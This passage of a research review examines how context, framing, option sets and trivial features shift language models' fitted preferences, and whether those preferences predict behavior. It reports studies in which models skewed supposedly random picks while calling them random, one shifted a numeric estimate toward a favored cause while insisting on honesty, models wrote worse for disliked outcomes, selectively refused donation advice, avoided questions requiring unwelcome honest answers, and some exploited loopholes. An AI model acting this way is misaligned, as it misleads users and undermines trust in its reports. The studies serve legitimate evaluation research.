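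The format also affected the apparent trend with capability. Among the 16 models with a capability score, more capable ones had better agreement between statements and choices (a correlation of 0.58) when the researchers allowed neutral answers only in the stated test. The relationship was not significant in the other two conditions.

### The same choice in different writing tasks

A chatbot more often has to choose between outcomes while writing something than in reply to a direct question about which it prefers, which people rarely ask. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. One version of each prompt contained only the question. In four others, the model had to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video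 blog script. It could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering "A" or "B".

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries in different contexts on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed between each pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 111 of the 300 tests (37 percent), while chance alone would produce about 15 such results. The share was 40 percent for the four questions of taste and 31 percent for the questions about democracy and life expectancy.

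Paraphrasing the question had much less effect than changing the context. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced significant differences in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 for changing the temperature.

Compared with their own averages, all five models shifted toward countries in the Global South when writing a video script, and toward countries in the Global North when they saw only the question. The bare question, which most utility studies use, therefore has its own effect on the answers and can't serve as a neutral baseline.

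The second experiment covered 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems and the model's own fate. The researchers fitted utilities separately for each context and fixed "no change" at zero. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, so the broad order hardly changed.

Rankings can correlate that highly and still disagree a lot about similar outcomes. If the 50 outcomes fell into five classes of ten, with the classes always in the same order but the outcomes within each class ordered at random every time, the average correlation between two rankings would still be 0.96. The real rankings were more stable than that within each group of outcomes, but 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The order of world events, which included nuclear war, was the most stable. The order of outcomes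 about human lives, which differed mainly in where the people lived, was among the least stable. For Qwen3-30B, the rankings of these outcomes in the two most different contexts had a correlation of only 0.42.

Some of the changes concern safety directly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for no regions in the other contexts.

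To see how trade-offs changed, Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of five contexts, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. The ratios in two contexts typically differed by less, a factor of about 1.55. Some pairs varied far more, but dividing by a utility close to zero magnifies small changes.

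These ratios also differ from the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues reported, which compare quantities of two goods. On a flat utility curve, a small difference in utility corresponds to a large difference in quantity, so the same shift between contexts could change an exchange rate by a factor of much more than 2.47.

The average shift in utility rank was about the same size for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2.6 places) and Llama 3.1 8B (2.7 places). Claude appeared to be the most sensitive to context and Llama the least, with significant shifts in 33 percent of tests for Claude and 12 percent for Llama. But Claude's answers were probably less noisy, which would make shifts of the same size easier to detect. The results therefore don't show that more capable models have less stable preferences.

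When the context changes, the model may value the outcomes differently, or it may predict what the reader of a Reddit post or a school essay would expect. In the second case, the model would be like a person who writes for both a newspaper and a comedy show and praises different countries in each, without changing their mind about any of them. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate these explanations. The effect on someone who relies on the model's text is the same either way.

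### Who is asking, and why

Trhlik and colleagues cite an earlier example from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic had its models choose between a change to their own situation, such as having a say in their training, and being slightly helpful, for example by saving a user several hours of work. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the change 47 percent of the time when asked plainly, 80 percent when the prompt said the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and 90 percent when the prompt noted that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 40, 45 and 57 percent. Mythos Preview went from 59 percent to more than 80 percent with either addition.

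The models ranked in the same order under every framing, so a developer could use such a test to compare models, as long as every model got the same prompt. The developer couldn't treat either 47 or 90 percent as Opus 4.6's true rate.

Anthropic also asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders. Mythos Preview gave an answer other than its most common one only 8 percent of the time. Someone who ran only this test would have concluded that its preferences were very stable and missed a shift of more than 20 percentage points.

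Another experiment in the card shows why rewording a question and asking a different one need separate tests. Mythos Preview chose between tasks, and Anthropic compared its preferences with its internal representations of emotions. The preferred tasks were linked most strongly to the representation of "awestruck" under a formal wording, a casual wording and a question about which task the model would most enjoy. The strongest link was to "desperate" when the question was about which task was most helpful. The word "prefer" could refer to enjoyment or helpfulness, and the model seems to have interpreted it here as closer to enjoyment.

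Even a small change of role can affect a model's ratings. Khan and colleagues had models rate pairs of cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The letters in each pair had the same content but expressed opposite cultural values. The role significantly affected the ratings for three of the six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. Newer models' answers may be more stable in some settings. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Claude Mythos 5's answers in welfare interviews as reasonably robust to framing, though less so than Claude Opus 4.8's.

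### Adding and removing options

Earlier studies varied the list of options. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had five models rank the possible answers to 1,140 exam questions. When they swapped two options, GPT-4o preferred the same one only 67 percent of the time. When it ranked the answers from worst to best instead of best to worst, the two complete rankings agreed 45 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 34 percent for the other models. Removing an answer changed the order of the rest, especially if the removed answer was the correct one. But exam questions are a poor guide to values, because a model may have no reason to rank one wrong answer above another.

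Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, used 1,079 moral dilemmas instead. Each had six possible actions, which expressed care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity (a concern for purity). The researchers gave the models one, two, three or all six actions. Care and fairness ranked highest in nearly every case. Lower priorities were less stable. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity action from several options, but agreed with it comparatively often when it was the only one.

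That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because someone can approve of an action and still think another is better. A question about a single action measures whether that action is acceptable, which comparisons can't determine. It is harder to explain why Llama 3 70B often chose the authority action from many options but rejected it when it appeared alone.

A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others, and so should have no effect on the choice. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire a nurse. Candidate A had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while candidate B had six and three. They then added candidate C, who had two and five years, less than A in both respects but more experience of patient care than B. Adding such a decoy made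 both models more likely to choose A. The same happened in five other occupations, except that GPT-4 showed no significant effect for mechanical engineers. Warning the models about the decoy didn't remove the bias.

The increase in A's probability when C is added is a more serious problem for a utility scale than the red bus and blue bus example. Under Thurstone's complete law, A wins only if its momentary value is the highest. Adding C gives A one more value to exceed, so A's probability can't rise. Elimination by aspects can't explain the increase either. It would require A's utility to depend on which other candidates are present.

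The direction of the effect has varied between models. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested decoys with products that differed in price and quality. The tuned model Flan-T5 chose the cheaper product 20 percentage points more often when the decoy was similar to it. When the decoy was similar to the more expensive product, the model chose that product 18 points less often, partly because it sometimes chose the decoy. With GPT-4, the decoy for the expensive product had a large effect in the usual direction, 38 points, and the decoy for the cheaper product had almost no effect.

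All these decoy results come from models released by 2023. In the more recent Jev test, an added option took probability mainly from the option it resembled, which is the opposite of the decoy effect. However, the added options in that test weren't designed as decoys.

### Features that should not matter

When two options are about equally good, trivial features may decide between them. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for such features in choices between numbers, first names and fictional cities. The study tested five models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini. Each model compared 200 pairs of each kind of item, in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question.

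The models shared several preferences. They chose the larger of two numbers 70 to 79 percent of the time, and 65 to 75 percent of the time they chose the name that was more popular among babies born in 2020. Most of them also favored names that begin with a vowel. Position affected Claude Haiku 4.5 much more than the other models. It chose the first of two names 82 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 57 percent for the others.

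Such tastes could also affect value measurements. For example, if a model favors large numbers in general, its utilities may rise faster with the number of lives or dollars than they otherwise would. Combining results from both orders of the options wouldn't remove this bias, because each number stays with its option.

The 50 wordings all paraphrased "Which of these two names do you prefer?" Wording accounted for 1 to 20 percent of the variation in the results, depending on the model and the kind of item. For Gemini 3 Flash, the wording made no significant difference with numbers or names.

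Blumer and colleagues also measured consistency by estimating the smallest share of choices they would have to reverse for all the choices to fit a single ranking. When the options were numbers, this share was about a third for the question "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" and only 0.2 percent for "Regarding these two numbers, which one would you put first?" The model apparently answered the second question by sorting the numbers by size, which made its choices almost perfectly consistent. A utility function would fit those choices extremely well without measuring what the model values.

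### Results that survive and results that do not

The table sorts the main results by how they fared when researchers changed the question.

| Result | Changes it survived | Changes that altered it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad order of outcomes, such as saving a life above receiving money and money above debt | Language, wording, labels, unrelated code, writing task | None in these experiments |
| Care and fairness as the top moral priorities | Number of options, in nearly all models | Showing one action at a time, in a few models |
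| Order of models on the same test | Who asks, and notes about training | Not tested further |
| Order of similar outcomes, such as lives in different regions | Paraphrasing, for the most part | Neutral option, writing task |
| Ratios between utilities | None reliably | Writing task |
| How often a model chooses one kind of outcome | Rewording, for the most part | Who asks, and notes about training |

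The size of the preference explains much of this pattern. A change of context that shifts two utilities slightly can't reverse the order of a saved life and a debt, but it can easily reverse the order of two lives in different regions. Any shift changes the ratios, however large the preference.

The results that hold up when the question changes are also the ones on which most people would agree. They could therefore come from a model's own values or from its knowledge of human judgments, and changing the question can't show which. The preferences that would distinguish one model from another are mostly finer. To measure them, researchers would have to fit each context separately, including the contexts in which people will use the model, and report the range of the results.

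## Tests of whether fitted preferences predict behavior

A ranking describes how a chooser compares outcomes, while a motive also leads the chooser to act to bring about the preferred one. For example, a judge at a dog show can rank fifty dogs consistently without wanting to own any of them. Someone who knew the judge's scores could predict further verdicts, but not whether the judge would buy the winning dog or get up early to walk it.

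Predicting more comparisons can't separate the two explanations, because both imply the same answers. The free answers that Mazeika and colleagues collected about an imaginary fire have the same limitation. A better test is to fit the model's preferences over outcomes first, then observe it doing something other than comparing those outcomes.

### Offering models the outcomes they ranked highly

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted preferences predict the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They used four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. They fitted a separate Thurstonian scale for each model and kind of outcome. On held-out pairs, the scales predicted 94.4 percent of choices on average and at least 88.9 percent in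 every case.

The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on the cause of an incident, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The researchers compared texts from pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other language models judged which text was better, without seeing the outcomes.

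The researchers also compared other pairs of prompts to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the judges preferred the text from the first prompt, leaving out ties.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First prompt won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct appeal for maximum effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
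| Model told it is "world-class" at the task | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| High-ranked outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

High-ranked outcomes gave no significant advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal for effort gave a significant advantage in 25.

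The many ties strengthen the null result. The judges picked a winner in only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs with high- and low-ranked outcomes. Even if the true win rate were 53.6 percent, the top of the interval, the high-ranked outcome would produce the better text in only about 3 more pairs per 100 than the low-ranked one.

### What the control conditions rule out

One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe the offer. A reader raised this objection to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's blog post about the study. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes, such as research on biological weapons, did affect the writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The effect of harmful outcomes shows that the models took the sponsor's offer into account, but not that they believed it, because a model trained to avoid helping with weapons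 may hold back even when it thinks the scenario is fictional.

The appeal for effort improved the models' writing, which is good evidence against another possibility, that they can't vary its quality or were already doing their best. It made the texts longer and more varied in vocabulary, and it moved 88 percent of 59 measured features in the direction the judges favored. High-ranked outcomes moved 52.5 percent of the features that way, about what chance would produce. The appeal also beat a prompt that offered funding for a children's hospital, while high-ranked outcomes did not.

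The win rate showed no reliable upward trend as the gap in utility between two outcomes grew, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't lead to better essays than no outcome. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the differences in utility were too small to matter. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference either.

The experiment doesn't rule out that models try less hard for outcomes they dislike. Most of its low-ranked outcomes were still good, such as saving one person instead of 1,000, so a model had no reason to write badly for them. The policies were an exception because the low-ranked ones included a national ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty. In the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the high-ranked side won 57.3 percent of the time. Ackerman traced this to worse writing for disliked policies rather than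 better writing for favored ones.

None of the control conditions shows whether preferences guide choices without affecting effort. A model may recommend one charity over another and still write equally good essays for both. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences from forced choices are not desires that motivate models, so those that seem misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. The first claim fits their evidence about effort, but the second goes beyond it, because a model that values lives unequally could do harm through its recommendations alone. They also left out the most capable models because of the cost.

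### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

Slama and colleagues tested advice as well as performance. They asked five leading models, which they did not name, to compare 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 asked which of two recipients to give it to. The rankings from the comparisons and from the advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

However, the two questions were almost the same. The researchers measured preferences by asking which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", and most people would want their donation to go to that entity. The near-perfect correlation shows that the models apply a stable judgment when they give advice, which matters to the people who receive it, but they could do this without a motive. In a later summary, Slama and colleagues describe simulated users whose priorities agreed or conflicted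 with the models' preferences, and again report that the advice matched the models' preferences. Advice that went against a user's own priorities would be better evidence of a motive.

The models also refused to give advice more often when they ranked the entities low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three models called the choice a personal decision in 96 to 99 percent of refusals involving the highest-ranked quarter of entities, compared with 51 to 61 percent for the lowest-ranked quarter. A user would have trouble noticing this pattern, since each refusal might seem reasonable by itself. But a model could also refuse to choose between two low-ranked recipients because it judges that neither deserves the money.

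To test whether preferences predict performance, the researchers told the models that a correct answer to a yes/no reading question would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. Even for the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for the most preferred.

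The researchers found no significant effect when the models worked as agents, using software tools to answer research questions and solve cybersecurity puzzles. They compared only the five most and five least preferred entities for each model, and they acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect.

Tests with one correct answer may also be poor at detecting extra effort. Before choosing the writing tasks, Ackerman found that even a strong appeal for effort didn't raise scores on three standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. A model already performing at its limit can't do better when it likes the outcome, although it could still do worse when it dislikes the outcome.

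### Stated values and choices in dilemmas

Other researchers have compared models' stated values with the actions they choose in written scenarios. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) describes ValueActionLens, a test in which models rated how much they agreed with each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or politics in the United States. In a separate task, the models chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one opposing it.

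Shen and colleagues report substantial gaps between the values models state and the actions they choose. Their main measure is an F1 score, where 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18. These scores make the gap look larger than it is. GPT-4o mini's statements and actions disagreed in only 15.5 percent of cases. Its F1 score is much lower than 84.5 percent agreement would suggest, apparently because the score measures agreement on the values a model rejected and leaves out cases where the model endorsed a value and chose the matching action.

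The "actions" were also only descriptions. One reads, in part, "I make decisions for my family about which health care provider to visit". A language model has no family, so choosing this sentence is more like answering a second questionnaire than acting. The test can expose inconsistent answers, but a model could pass it without acting on any value. The answer format also matters, since Mahajan and colleagues found that allowing neutral answers could raise or lower the agreement between stated and revealed values.

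*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used dilemmas posted on Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o identified the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these values into four broad categories. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose an option in each of 5,728 dilemmas. All three models favored exploration and growth over benevolence and connection.

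This seems to conflict with questionnaire results, because most models that Rozen and colleagues tested put caring for close others near the top. But Chen and colleagues didn't ask their models to state their values, so the comparison is between different models and categories. The people who wrote the posts may also have described the growth option more favorably. To find a real gap, a researcher would need to measure both kinds of preference in the same models and check what human advisers recommend in the same dilemmas.

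Games make predictions easier to check because every choice has known payoffs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then predicted how the models would play. It used only the final round of each game, where a player doesn't have to plan for later rounds. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would earn for themselves. Errors about the other player's earnings and the effect on the environment varied with the game and the model. Fitted preferences can therefore fail to predict choices even when planning and effort don't affect those choices.

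### Choosing tasks and then doing them

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices between tasks and required each model to start the one it chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. The models generally chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors, even when the outputs were equally long. The difference was larger in more capable models.

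In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The researchers estimated that the models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14 percent of the time.

The models also nearly always favored questions designed to produce the kind of text they write when they can write about anything. What they write freely therefore seems to predict what they choose to work on. However, a language model wrote these questions, while people wrote the others, and the models also preferred well-written questions, so writing quality may explain part of the result.

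These choices are closer to behavior than a choice between a kayak and a coffee mug, and they support the idea that preferences can guide choices. They don't show that a model works harder on a task it prefers. Wang and colleagues stopped the longer professional tasks after 300 tokens, without telling the models in advance, so those tasks couldn't measure the quality of finished work.

What the models did when free to choose also depended on the setting. When they could write about anything, 84 percent of their essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. With software tools and free time, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. In an earlier agent experiment from *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Claude Opus 4 sometimes stopped to reflect when another option would have made it more productive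 at its task of reading letters. It described the pause as good for its learning. Such behavior may reveal a preference, but other models in the experiment exploited loopholes or refused to take part, which makes the choices hard to interpret.

### Preferences that affect supposedly neutral work

The best evidence that stated preferences influence behavior comes from tasks where the user asked the model to set them aside. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a group of friends asked the model to pick one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity.

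Giving GPT-5.5 a clock as a source of random numbers reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often read the time before deciding which activity odd or even numbers stood for. A coin-flip tool reduced it to 0.14. The models mostly presented their picks as random. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

The preference ratings may partly measure a model's estimate of what is good for people, since the low-rated activities tended to be riskier, more expensive or more controversial. GPT-5.5's ratings of how much each activity would benefit the user predicted its picks almost as well as its preferences did. After controlling for the benefit ratings, the correlation between its preferences and its picks was still 0.49. For Claude Opus 4.8 at its second-highest setting, the benefit ratings explained the picks better than the preferences did.

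A promised outcome can also change a model's answer. Betley and colleagues asked models for their most accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates toward the side that favored the good cause. In one case, where the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while insisting it was being honest.

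This result may differ from Zhou and Ackerman's because changing an estimate takes one step, while winning a writing competition requires a better text and depends on the judges. The bet also included a bad cause, so the models may have been avoiding harm, as they did when they wrote worse for a harmful sponsor. The researchers inferred the models' moral values from the shifts themselves, so this experiment doesn't test a fitted utility scale.

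An exploratory experiment measured effort more directly by asking models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a recipient, using a tool that always failed, and counting the attempts before each model stopped. The number of attempts correlated with the model's stated preference for a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, a correlation of 0.42 could easily arise by chance.

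This is the clearest sign so far that preferences can affect effort, and it comes from more capable models than Zhou and Ackerman tested. But models that refuse to send money to some recipients may also give up sooner on others they consider questionable. Comparing only recipients that a model considers harmless, with enough of them to measure a small effect, would show whether models persist longer for outcomes they like or give up sooner on ones they dislike.
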